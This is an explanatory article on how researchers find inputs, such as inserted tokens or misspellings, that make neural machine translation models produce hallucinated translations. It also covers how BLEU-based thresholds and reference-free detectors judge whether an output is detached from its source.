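# How to find inputs that make translation models hallucinate

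## What a hallucinated translation is and why people search for one

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate text from one human language into another. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust until it reproduces example translations. Such systems work well between widely used languages, but they occasionally return a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the input. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which later work usually cites as Lee and colleagues, called these outputs hallucinations and described a way to provoke them that several later studies adapt.

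### How the model produces a translation

Most models in this literature have an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, now the most widely used version. Before the network processes the text, a separate step cuts it into tokens. This step keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces, so "untethered" might become "un", "tether" and "ed". The paper's English–German model had a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Because the splitting depends on spelling, one wrong letter can replace a single familiar token with several odd ones.

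The encoder turns each source token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the standard Transformer). It then updates these vectors in six layers, and in each layer every position draws on every other. The encoder outputs one vector per source token, called an encoder state, which reflects both the token and the tokens around it.

The decoder then writes the translation from left to right, one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a weight to every encoder state and takes a weighted average of the states, so some source words count more than others. The weights sum to one, and this step is called cross-attention. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, plots the weights for an English–German system translating the sentence "history is a great teacher". When the decoder produces "ist", it gives a high weight to "is". The system learned this pairing from training on whole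 sentences, without being trained to match words.

From this average, and from the tokens already written, the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a source sentence x and a translation y of J tokens, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_J | y₁ … y_{J−1}, x)

Every factor after the first depends on the source and the translation so far. Hallucinations are possible because the decoder can predict a plausible next word largely from the unfinished translation, and the formula sets no minimum on the source's influence. If that influence fades, the decoder can continue with grammatical text about something else, and each stray token then helps determine the next. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando and colleagues (2022) therefore expected a hallucination to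 show up as a fall in source contribution, the share of each predicted token that an attribution method traces to the source. They provoked failures by inserting a placeholder for an unknown word into the decoder's earlier output, and in the hallucinations that followed, the model made little use of the source tokens.

Finding the most probable translation exactly would take too much computation, so decoders approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step until it produces an end-of-sentence token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial translations at each step and chooses among the finished ones. Suppose "the" has probability 0.6 as a first token and "a" has 0.4, but the best continuation after "the" has probability 0.3 and the best one after "a" has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses "the" and ends with a translation of probability 0.18. A beam of two keeps both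 first tokens and finds the translation with probability 0.36. *A Survey on Document-level Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a beam of four produces significantly better translations than greedy decoding but takes 25 to 50 per cent more time.

With either method, the same sentence normally yields the same translation, so a failure can be reproduced. Chat-based language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, which means a failure may not recur. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) sampled again from ChatGPT on inputs that had produced hallucinations, and the vast majority of the hallucinations disappeared.

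### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a translation whose content is detached from the source sentence, whether or not it reads fluently. A translation that only gets a name or a verb wrong is not a hallucination, because it is still a recognisable attempt at the sentence. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two main kinds and gives a German–English example of each.

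In the first example, the source sentence is "das kann man nur feststellen, wenn die kontrollen mit einer großen intensität durchgeführt werden", which says that only more rigorous controls would detect something. The model's translation opens with "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and closes with "it is a privilege to fight". This is a detached hallucination, which is fluent but has little or no relation to the source. The second source sentence, "1995 das produktionsvolumen von 30 millionen pizzen wird erreicht", is about producing 30 million pizzas. The output starts "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", repeats "has been" twice more, and never mentions pizza. An inadequate translation that repeats words or phrases in this way is an oscillatory hallucination.

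Both examples come from an experiment in which Raunak and colleagues trained small models on 160,000 sentence pairs and, for all but one model, added about 21,000 deliberately mismatched pairs. The models failed differently depending on how the pairs were mismatched. In one version, 21 German sentences appeared a thousand times each, every time beside a different unrelated English sentence. The model oscillated on 16 of those 21 sentences when translating them. In another version, 21 English sentences appeared a thousand times each, every time beside a different unrelated German sentence. That model hallucinated on 9 of the same 21 test sentences, and 8 of its outputs repeated an English training sentence word for word. The model with clean training data hallucinated on none. From English into German, the two counts fell to 10 and 2. Given those lower counts and the very small test set, the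 results suggest a link between kinds of noise and kinds of failure but don't establish a general rule.

Translations can also be detached from the source to different degrees. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, separate fully detached translations from strongly detached ones, which keep some connection to the source. For example, one of their models turned a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm into a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, keeping only the city. Their professional translators identified 294 hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

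Researchers disagree about whether outputs that stop far too early or merely copy the source are also hallucinations. Agarwal and colleagues discuss both as hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues exclude both to keep hallucinations separate from other faults, and Guerreiro, Voita and Martins treat truncated output as a separate error. Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, include abrupt endings and outputs that stay mostly in the source language. A search that counts copies as hallucinations will therefore report more successes on the same model than one that doesn't.

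Researchers use "hallucination" even more broadly for large language models. ChatGPT's failures in the 2023 study were often text in the wrong language, surplus text, or a reply explaining that it could not translate the sentence. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts refusals and wrong-language output as hallucinations because the model has failed to follow its instruction. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, add a milder category, an otherwise correct translation with a word or two of invented content. In their example, the English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and the Dutch output attributes the program to North Korea. That addition could badly embarrass a customer, but the translation as a whole stays close to the source. Results for large language models and dedicated translation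 models are comparable only if they use the same definition of hallucination.

Hallucinations are also classified by their input. A natural hallucination occurs on an unaltered sentence. A hallucination under perturbation occurs when the model translates a sentence acceptably but fails drastically after a small change to it, such as an extra token or a misspelling. The usual check for the second kind is a two-threshold test on translation quality. Guerreiro and colleagues noted in 2023 that this test measures the size of the drop in quality but does not by itself establish that the output is detached from the source.

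### Why researchers do not simply wait

On clean text in well-supported languages, hallucinations are too rare to collect by chance. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins looked for natural ones in translations of about 1.3 million German sentences that their model had not seen in training. They used several automatic detectors to pick 3,415 translations for human inspection, including many of the worst-scoring ones. Even among these, only 9 per cent were hallucinations, and 60 per cent were correct translations.

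The 2023 study gives hallucination rates across 64 translation directions into and out of English, for the M2M-100 family of multilingual models and for SMaLL100, a compact model derived from the largest of them. "Resource" here means how much translated text exists for a language pair.

| Model (parameters) | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 (330 million) | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
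| M2M-100 small (418 million) | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100 medium (1.2 billion) | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100 large (12 billion) | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0.000% |

The worst figure in the last column amounts to one sentence in 4,000, and the largest model produced no detected hallucinations in the ten high-resource directions. In the first column, a researcher can translate a few hundred ordinary sentences and expect to see failures, at least in the worst directions. The medians for the three M2M-100 models lie between 1.4 and 2.9 per cent, so a few very bad language pairs pull the averages up. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, still describe the problem as acute for translation from Sinhala into English and attribute it to the weak alignment between the two languages in current models. The rarity of hallucinations is therefore a much stronger reason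 to search for them in German or French than in Sinhala.

People also search for hallucinations by perturbing sentences because the original sentence serves as a control, so an experimenter can tie the failure to one token or one letter. Even rare failures can do real damage, because a fluent translation gives no warning to a reader who does not know the source language. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations in the 2023 study contained toxic text, and exact matches for toxic hallucinations appeared in the web data behind the models' training set.

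The argument against searching is that provoked failures may differ from the ones users meet. Guerreiro and colleagues made this criticism in 2022 of most earlier work, which altered the input, corrupted the training data or used text from an unfamiliar domain, and then relied on detectors that nobody had validated on ordinary text. The criticism is fair for conclusions drawn from such experiments, but it is weaker against searching as a stress test, which aims to learn whether a given model can hallucinate at all.

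### The search task

Let f stand for the model together with its decoding method, so that f(x) is the translation it returns for x. A search usually begins from a seed sentence x whose translation f(x) is acceptable. The task is then:

find x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k such that f(x′) is unrelated to x

Here d counts changes, such as inserted tokens or deleted letters, and k is a small number, often 1. Requiring an acceptable f(x) excludes sentences that the model could not translate in the first place. The limit on d is meant to keep the meaning of x′ close to that of x, so that a correct translation of one can be used to judge the model's translation of the other. Counting changes does this only roughly, since inserting a single "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and should change its translation.

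Even with k = 1, a seed of 20 tokens has 21 places for an insertion, so a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens gives 777,000 candidates. Two insertions give hundreds of billions. Testing each candidate takes one run of the model, so a search procedure needs a way to choose which candidates to test within its query budget, the number of translations it may request.

A second version of the task has no seed, and the goal is to find any input z such that f(z) is unrelated to z. The search can then include text from unfamiliar domains and strings that no person would write. But with no earlier translation to compare with, someone must judge the output directly against z, and it is unclear what a faithful translation of gibberish would be. If z must be an ordinary sentence, the task is to find natural hallucinations.

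The methods a searcher can use depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit text and read the translation, like any user of an online service. With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights, and can therefore inspect its attention weights and compute gradients, which measure how quickly a chosen score would rise or fall with a tiny change to each number in the input vectors. Gradients can show which changes are promising before the model translates any candidates, whereas a black-box searcher has to learn from the outputs alone.

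Limited access to a model also restricts how researchers can judge its outputs. Guerreiro and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their 2023 survey of natural hallucinations because their detector for detached output requires access to the model's internals, which OpenAI does not expose. Vasileva and Sim had no attention weights available when checking translations, so they ran a separate word-alignment program and flagged any run of two or three words in the translation that matched nothing in the source.

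## Deciding whether an output is a hallucination

A search can produce thousands of translations, far more than anyone could read, so a program usually decides which of them count as hallucinations. Most studies of perturbed inputs use some version of the two-threshold test, which goes back to Agarwal and colleagues. It needs a seed sentence and a reference, meaning a trusted translation of the seed that serves as the standard of comparison. The test has four steps:

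1. Translate the seed and score the result against the reference.
2. Discard the seed unless this score is above a certain value, here called the seed limit.
3. Perturb the seed and translate it again.
4. Score the new output, and count a hallucination if the score is below a much lower value, here called the failure limit.

The seed limit turns the earlier requirement that the model translate the unaltered sentence acceptably into a minimum score. The failure limit excludes ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong name, because these leave most of the sentence recognisable. A translation whose score falls to a value between the two limits does not count as a hallucination. With limits of 0.09 and 0.01, a fall from 0.60 to 0.05 does not count, although the translation has lost nearly all of its score, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.005 does.

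### BLEU and adjusted BLEU

The usual score is BLEU, which measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. Let p₁ be the share of the output's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its word pairs, and p₃ and p₄ the shares of its runs of three and four words. A word that the output repeats earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. Then:

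BLEU = BP × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × p₄^w₄

BP penalizes short outputs. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r. The four exponents are weights, and people generally make them equal, as *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research* explains.

Ordinary BLEU works poorly on single sentences, because the whole product is zero if no run of four words matches. A decent translation can therefore score the same as an unrelated one. Adjusted BLEU drops the longer runs. *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the 2018 paper, gives the weights as 1.0 for single words and 0.8 for word pairs, chosen to reward any words in common. If a program uses these weights as they stand, the formula becomes:

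adjusted BLEU = BP × p₁ × p₂^0.8

The result can depend on whether the program rescales the weights and smooths the score. The weights add up to 1.8, and scaling them to add up to 1 raises every score between 0 and 1. Smoothing keeps the score from falling to zero when no word pairs match. One smoothing method in NLTK, a Python library for processing text, replaces the first zero count with ½.

The table applies the formula to three outputs, in lower case and with punctuation marks counted as words. The first, "this can only be detected if the controls are more rigorous", is a made-up good translation of the German sentence about controls from the previous section. The reference has "controls undertaken are" instead of "the controls are". The second is the output about blood and the wheel of history that Raunak and colleagues printed for the same sentence. The third is the sentence about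 a Stockholm hotel that one model produced from a complaint about ticket prices.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | Weights as they stand | With smoothing | With smoothing and scaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 11/12 | 8/11 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| "Blood alone moves…" | 1/24 | 0/23 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| Stockholm hotel | 6/16 | 0/15 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.13 |

The "blood" sentence shares only the full stop with its reference. The hotel sentence shares "the", "is", "in", "Stockholm", a comma and a full stop with its reference, but no two of these appear side by side in the same order in both. Without smoothing, both outputs score below a failure limit of 0.01. With smoothing, the hotel sentence scores above that limit, and with scaled weights as well it scores 0.13, which would count as an acceptable translation under a seed limit of 0.09. Anyone who uses the limits from an earlier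 study therefore also needs to use its scoring program.

### The limits that studies chose

BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but many papers multiply it by 100, so a limit of 0.01 on one scale is 1 on the other. The table keeps each study's scale. It includes a single-threshold version from *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022), which applied the failure limit to unaltered sentences. The spBLEU score is BLEU computed on pieces of words, which makes it fairer to languages with little training data.

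| Study | Score | Seed limit | Failure limit | Failed output compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, according to *Hallucination* | adjusted BLEU | 0.09 | 0.01 | model's first translation |
| Raunak and colleagues | adjusted BLEU | 0.09 | 0.01 | model's first translation |
| Ferrando and colleagues | BLEU × 100 | 20 | 3 | reference |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023 | spBLEU × 100 | 9, then the best 20% of seeds | 3 | reference |
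| Yan and colleagues | adjusted BLEU | none | 0.01 | reference |

The 2023 study compared several models, so a seed qualified only if every model's translation of it scored above 9. Guerreiro and colleagues then ranked the qualifying seeds by their average score across models and kept the top fifth. Every model was therefore tested on the same sentences, and the sample was the same size for each language. However, this rule can leave a language with too few seeds. They had to exclude Tamil for this reason, even though it was one of the languages in which their models often hallucinated on unaltered text.

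The last column of the table matters when the model's first translation and the reference use different words for the same thing. Suppose the reference is "doctors arrived late because of heavy traffic" and the model's first translation is "physicians arrived late because roads were congested". That translation scores 0.18 in adjusted BLEU, with the weights as they stand and no smoothing, so the seed qualifies. Here are two possible translations of the perturbed sentence:

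| Translation after the perturbation | Score against the reference | Score against the first translation |
|---|---|---|
| heavy traffic delayed doctors | 0.15 | 0 |
| physicians were delayed as roads were congested | 0 | 0.24 |

Both are correct, but each version of the test would flag one of them as a hallucination. A searcher can compute both scores and count an output as a hallucination only if both are low, which requires no extra translations. This rule would accept both sentences here as correct, and it should rarely miss a detached output, since such an output seldom resembles either text.

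### What the test gets wrong

As the examples above show, the test's most obvious fault is that it counts shared words and so misses paraphrases. At the seed limit this only discards good seeds, but at the failure limit it counts paraphrases as hallucinations. The second error should be uncommon when a single token has changed, because the model would have to reword nearly the whole sentence, but it becomes more likely as sentences get shorter.

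Yan and colleagues' results suggest how large the problem can be without a seed limit. They trained an English–German model on a standard news-translation dataset and ran it on text from other fields. Their rule flagged 121 of 2,000 legal sentences, 679 of 2,000 subtitles and 868 of 2,000 sentences from information technology. The model may well have hallucinated often on unfamiliar text, but some of the 868 are probably just poor or reworded translations. Technical strings and subtitles tend to be short, and without smoothing, any output that shares no word pair with the reference scores zero. Yan and colleagues report only that the limit did "quite well" in preliminary experiments.

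Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tried a similar rule on clean text, flagging translations that scored below 1 per cent on chrF2, which counts matching sequences of characters instead of words. The rule flagged only two of about 1.3 million translations, although their translators had found 294 hallucinations in a small selection from the same set. Unrelated English sentences still share many short letter sequences, so their chrF2 scores seldom come near zero. A 1 per cent limit flagged over 40 per cent of the sentences in another study, and the choice of score probably explains part of the difference.

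Word overlap can also rank a false sentence above a true one. The 2018 article *Hallucination in Neural NLG* gives an example from programs that describe data in words. If the reference is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", the false sentence "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" would probably get a higher BLEU score than a correct description split into two sentences. A high score is therefore no evidence that a translation is accurate. The two-threshold test would correctly flag neither description, since neither is detached.

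A very low score does not prove detachment. The 2023 study prints several ChatGPT outputs that its test flagged. One is plainly detached, since the source is about Italian as an everyday language and the Croatian output is about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist Alliance. In another case, the source is a misspelled sentence about sharks. ChatGPT answered with a request in Lithuanian to translate that sentence, then quoted it in English with the spelling corrected. This answer is useless and shares almost no words with a Lithuanian reference, but its content comes directly from the source.

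To find out how often this happens, Guerreiro and colleagues checked their perturbation cases with the detectors they used for natural hallucinations. Those detectors would also have caught more than 85 per cent of the cases. The rest were mostly severe mistranslations, including copies of the source and text in the wrong language. This is good evidence that the test mostly finds real hallucinations in large multilingual models. However, average rates in the experiment were below 0.3 per cent at every resource level, so the 85 per cent figure probably rests on few cases. It also presumably leaves out ChatGPT, the model whose failures differed most from ordinary hallucinations, because one of the detectors cannot run on it.

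### Detectors that need no reference

A searcher whose seed text has no reference translation, or who has no seed text at all, needs another way to judge outputs. The simplest is to count repetitions. Raunak and colleagues count how often the most frequent four-word sequence in the translation occurs, then do the same for the source. If the translation's count is higher by at least two, they treat the output as a possible oscillatory hallucination. The rule catches their pizza example because the translation contains "has been in the" three times, while no four-word sequence in the German source repeats.

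The rule misses milder cases. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins give the example "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia". The rule does not flag it because "is the name of" occurs twice, only one more than the source's maximum. On their human-labelled data, the rule flagged 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations and no other translations.

Raunak and colleagues built this count into an estimator for whole collections of translations. It works in four steps:

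1. Translate every source sentence and measure how similar in meaning each translation is to its source.
2. Keep the least similar 1 per cent.
3. Among these, flag translations that fail the repetition rule.
4. Also flag translations that the model gave for more than one distinct source sentence.

The last step targets models that output a memorised training sentence when given unfamiliar input. Getting the same translation for different source sentences is weak evidence by itself, since many sentences can correctly be translated as "thank you", so the estimator also requires low similarity.

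They used the estimator to see whether a model passes its hallucinations on when people use its output as training data. The estimator flagged 41 sentences in the original German–English dataset of 160,000 pairs. When a model trained on that clean data translated the same sources again, the estimator flagged 120. It flagged 688 when the model's training data also included repeated English sentences paired with unrelated German ones. In a larger experiment with a million English sentences, a model trained with the same kind of noise produced 176,184 translations that recurred across sources, and the estimator flagged 7,280 of them.

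Because the estimator keeps only the bottom 1 per cent of a million sentences, it can never flag more than 10,000, however many hallucinations there are. It can show that one model is worse than another, but it can't give a hallucination rate. Raunak and colleagues also found that it missed many oscillatory outputs. In each experiment, between 17 and 154 translations failed the repetition rule, but at most two of those were in the least similar 1 per cent.

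The similarity score in the estimator came from LASER, which turns sentences in many languages into vectors that lie close together when the sentences have similar meanings. A wide angle between the vectors of the source and the translation suggests that the two sentences are unrelated. LaBSE works in the same way, but its developers also trained it to rank candidate translations of a sentence. When the input is perturbed, comparing the output with the seed is safer, because a misspelling could disturb the similarity program as well as the translation model.

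A related method uses a program trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. This product also falls when a translation merely leaves something out, because the full source does not follow from an incomplete translation, so the method flags many incomplete translations that are not hallucinations.

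Quality estimation programs such as COMET-QE use only the source and the output to predict how good a translation is. Their training data contains few terrible translations, so they may be unreliable on hallucinations.

With access to the model's probabilities, a searcher can also measure how confident the model was. For an output of L tokens, the score is the average log-probability:

(1/L) × [log P(y₁ | x) + … + log P(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)]

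The score would be −0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and −2.30 if every token had a probability of 0.1. The model already computes these probabilities while translating, so calculating the score takes almost no extra computation. Full access to the model also allows detectors based on source contribution, which a later section explains.

### How the detectors compare on human labels

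To compare these methods, someone has to decide independently which outputs are hallucinations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had professional translators label the 3,415 German–English translations described earlier. They had selected, for each detector, the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4 per cent. This was a sensible way to find rare failures, but it missed any hallucinations that none of the detectors ranked near the bottom, so every detector may look better at finding hallucinations than it is.

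In their comparison, average log-probability was the best detector that needed no reference translation, and it performed about as well as COMET, a quality score that uses one. COMET-QE found fewer than half as many hallucinations as either. It did well on oscillatory outputs but missed almost all the fully detached ones. To reduce false alarms, they also tried keeping only the flagged outputs that had a low COMET-QE score, but this discarded nearly 80 per cent of the hallucinations that log-probability had found.

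Dale and colleagues then tested more methods on the same translations, counting 323 of them as hallucinations instead of 294. The next table gives two measures as percentages. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a worse score than a randomly chosen other translation, so guessing would give 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the limit is set to catch 90 per cent of all hallucinations. The table lists the detectors in order of their AUC on all hallucinations.

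| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| Entailment in both directions | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| Source contribution | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET (uses a reference) | 83.4 | 87.7 | 19.2 | 12.6 |
| Average log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
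| chrF (uses a reference) | 75.4 | 89.6 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |

LaBSE is the best all-round choice in this table, and it needs only the source and the output, so it also works on models available only through an online service. Its large lead over LASER is a reason to doubt the similarity step in Raunak's estimator, although Dale and colleagues tested a newer version of LASER. Even with LaBSE, catching 90 per cent of all hallucinations means reading about four flagged translations for each real hallucination. Fully detached hallucinations are much easier to detect, with seven in ten flags correct. These figures come from a single German–English model and from translations that other detectors had already picked out as suspicious, so they may not hold for perturbed inputs or other languages.

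Benkirane, Gongas and Pelles (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, tested large language models as judges in 16 translation directions, without special training for the task. They measured agreement with the correct labels by the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In high-resource languages, Llama3-70B beat the previous best detector by as much as 0.16 on average. In low-resource languages, where hallucinations are most common, the language models had a smaller advantage over earlier detectors, and Claude Sonnet beat the other language models by an average of 0.03. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the ranking is a poor guide to which judge to use now.

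## Inserting one token

The simplest way to provoke a hallucination is to insert a single token into a sentence that the model translates well. Agarwal and colleagues described this method in 2018 and reported that a simple search easily finds hallucinations in many common variations of the network. Later studies used the same method but tried fewer tokens and positions.

### The original procedure

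According to *Hallucination*, the search combines insertions with the two-threshold test:

1. Translate every sentence in a test set and keep those that score above the seed limit, 0.09 in adjusted BLEU.
2. Make a list of tokens to insert. It contains the 100 most common tokens, the 100 rarest, 100 chosen at random from the rest, and the punctuation marks.
3. Insert one of these tokens into one of the kept sentences. The token can go at the beginning, at the end, just before the last token, or at a random place in the middle.
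4. Translate the new sentence, and count a hallucination if the result scores no higher than the failure limit of 0.01.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other tokens, positions and sentences.

Here is what step 3 does to a made-up seed, "der zug kommt heute spät ." ("the train is coming late today"), when the inserted token is "und" ("and"):

| Position | New sentence |
|---|---|
| Beginning | und der zug kommt heute spät . |
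| Random middle | der zug und kommt heute spät . |
| Just before the last token | der zug kommt heute spät und . |
| End | der zug kommt heute spät . und |

A good translation of any of these would still be about a late train, so a score near zero suggests that the model is no longer translating the sentence, rather than just adjusting its translation for the new word.

The search is expensive. If a searcher tries every token at every position, the number of translations per seed is:

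1 + (number of tokens × number of positions)

With 20 punctuation marks, the list has 320 tokens. Inserting each token at four positions gives 1,280 insertions, so each seed requires 1,281 translations, and 3,000 seeds require about 3.8 million. With this many attempts, a large share of seeds can produce a hallucination even if each insertion rarely works. For example, if each insertion had an independent one in a thousand chance of causing a hallucination, about 72 per cent of seeds would produce at least one.

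### What the first experiments found

The main model in 2018 was a small version of Google's translation system, built from recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one token at a time and carries a running summary, called its state, from each token to the next. The encoder had one layer, which read the sentence in both directions, and the decoder had two layers.

*Hallucination* reports that, on a standard German–English test set from 2016, insertions made this model hallucinate on 73 per cent of sentences with greedy decoding and 48 per cent with beam search. These figures come from a very thorough search on one small, outdated model, so they are not comparable with the rates in later studies. The gap between them shows that the decoding method can determine whether an insertion works. Greedy decoding is faster, so one option is to search with it and then retest the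 successful insertions with the decoding method that users get. This would miss any sentence that fails only under beam search.

Agarwal and colleagues also varied the size of the network and of its vocabulary. Raising the vocabulary setting from 16,000 to 32,000 significantly reduced hallucinations. A larger vocabulary splits fewer words into pieces, but the experiment does not show that this caused the reduction.

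They also tested a tiny Transformer, with two layers instead of the standard six and vectors of 128 numbers instead of 512. Insertions made it hallucinate on 15 per cent of sentences on average. Its ordinary BLEU score was 17.5, slightly below those of the recurrent models, so better translation in general cannot explain why it hallucinated less than they did. Something about its architecture or training probably made it more resistant.

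### Attempts to make the model resistant

Agarwal and colleagues then tried several changes to the recurrent model, including standard forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They tried dropout, switching off a random tenth of the units in certain layers at each training step. They also tried penalising large weights in different parts of the network in turn.

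Other changes tested whether hallucinations come from instability in the decoder, a possible explanation that Raunak and colleagues attribute to the 2018 study. Some recurrent networks are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in their state can grow at each step until the outputs have nothing in common. An inserted token could supply that first difference. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2016) introduced a simple network, proved that it never behaves chaotically, and showed that it predicted words about as well as the usual kinds. If chaos caused the hallucinations, putting this network into the translation model should have reduced them, but they increased significantly. This counts against chaos as the main cause, though not conclusively, because replacing the network also changes what the model learns.

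The recurrent model hallucinated least when it was trained with data augmentation. Agarwal and colleagues added a perturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set. Presumably each copy kept the original translation, so that the model would learn to ignore the extra token.

However, augmentation mainly protected the model against the kinds of token and the positions it had seen in training. If the developers of an augmented model inserted common tokens at the end of training sentences, a test that does the same will make the model look safer than it is. The searcher should also try rare tokens and other positions.

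### Cheaper versions of the search

Raunak and colleagues made three changes to the procedure:

- They inserted whole words before the program split the sentence into tokens. The 2018 search worked on the split sentence, so it could insert a fragment that nobody would type.
- They used only the first position.
- They drew 30 words at random from the 100 most common, to keep the altered sentences as plausible as possible.

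This reduces the number of translations per seed to 31, but the search found few hallucinations in ordinary sentences. In each of three comparisons, it covered 100 randomly chosen training sentences, and between one and four of them failed. The three runs produced eight hallucinations from at most 9,000 insertions. Sentences that the model had memorised failed much more often, which a later section explains.

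Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, inserted one random token at the beginning of each seed, chosen from the same four classes as in the 2018 study. The table compares what each approach can cover with 100,000 translations, assuming every seed is usable.

| Search | Translations per seed | Seeds covered |
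|---|---|---|
| 320 tokens at four positions | 1,281 | 78 |
| 30 tokens at the first position | 31 | 3,225 |
| One token at the first position | 2 | 50,000 |

Xu and colleagues drew 50,000 English sentences from the 18 million sentence pairs used to train a standard-size English–Chinese Transformer. They used ordinary BLEU, with a seed limit of 0.3 and a failure limit of 0.03, and excluded outputs that mostly copied the English source.

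Insertion produced 1,307 hallucinations from the 50,000 sentences drawn, or one for every 38. The rate among well-translated sentences should be higher, since the 50,000 also included sentences that fell below the seed limit. Misspelling words in the same sentences produced 623 hallucinations, and capitalising words produced 270.

One insertion therefore succeeded far more often here than in Raunak and colleagues' random samples, even though the model had over a hundred times as much training data. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because a clumsy but related translation can fall below the failure limit more easily with ordinary BLEU than with adjusted BLEU. The choice of tokens may matter too, because Xu and colleagues included rare tokens and punctuation, but they did not report results for each class.

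Larger multilingual models are harder to make hallucinate in high-resource languages. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) inserted frequent tokens at the beginning of English sentences, also tested misspelling and capitalisation, and translated the results into 31 languages. None of the three M2M-100 models hallucinated in any of the five high-resource languages. The smallest hallucinated in 11 of the 19 mid-resource languages and 5 of the 7 low-resource ones, and the largest still hallucinated in 4 of those 7. ChatGPT hallucinated in 10 of the 19 mid-resource languages, though at an average rate of only 0.18 per cent.

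These counts combine all three kinds of perturbation, so insertion alone must account for fewer cases. In a high-resource language, someone who tries only one token per seed sentence should expect to find almost no hallucinations, and will need to try more tokens per seed or choose seeds better.

### Where to insert the token

All three later studies inserted tokens at the beginning, but the 2018 evidence for doing so is contradictory. Raunak and colleagues cite the 2018 experiments as showing that the first position is the most reliable. *Hallucination* reports at one point that the first position produced the fewest hallucinations, and later that putting a common token there was the most reliable method.

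The first statement is about the ordinary recurrent model, while the second comes after the results for the model trained on augmented data. Both could be true if augmentation gave less protection at the beginning than elsewhere. But *Hallucination* also summarises a paper by Raunak and colleagues, and the second statement is worded very much like theirs, so it may not be an independent account of the 2018 results. The best position for recurrent models therefore remains uncertain, and it would be sensible to compare all four positions on a small sample first.

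The evidence is better for Transformers. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, studied a Romanian–English Transformer trained on noisy data. They selected 200 sentences whose translations human judges had rated at least 85 out of 100. None of the sentences contained an unknown token, the placeholder for text outside the model's vocabulary.

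They then inserted this placeholder at different positions in the sentence and measured how much the translation changed, using BLEU with the model's original translation as the reference. The translation changed most when the placeholder was near the beginning, and less the later it appeared.

Internal measurements by Xu and colleagues also suggest that the start of a sentence has a special role in these failures. When their model hallucinated, it relied unusually heavily on the first few source tokens, even if the misspelled or capitalised words were elsewhere. These measurements don't compare insertion positions directly, but with a Transformer and a limited number of queries, it makes sense to try the first position first.

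### Which token to insert

Tang and colleagues also inserted "e", a frequent Romanian token meaning "is", at the same positions in the same 200 sentences. It did much less harm than the unknown token. Since only the inserted token differed, this is good evidence that this model was especially sensitive to unknown tokens.

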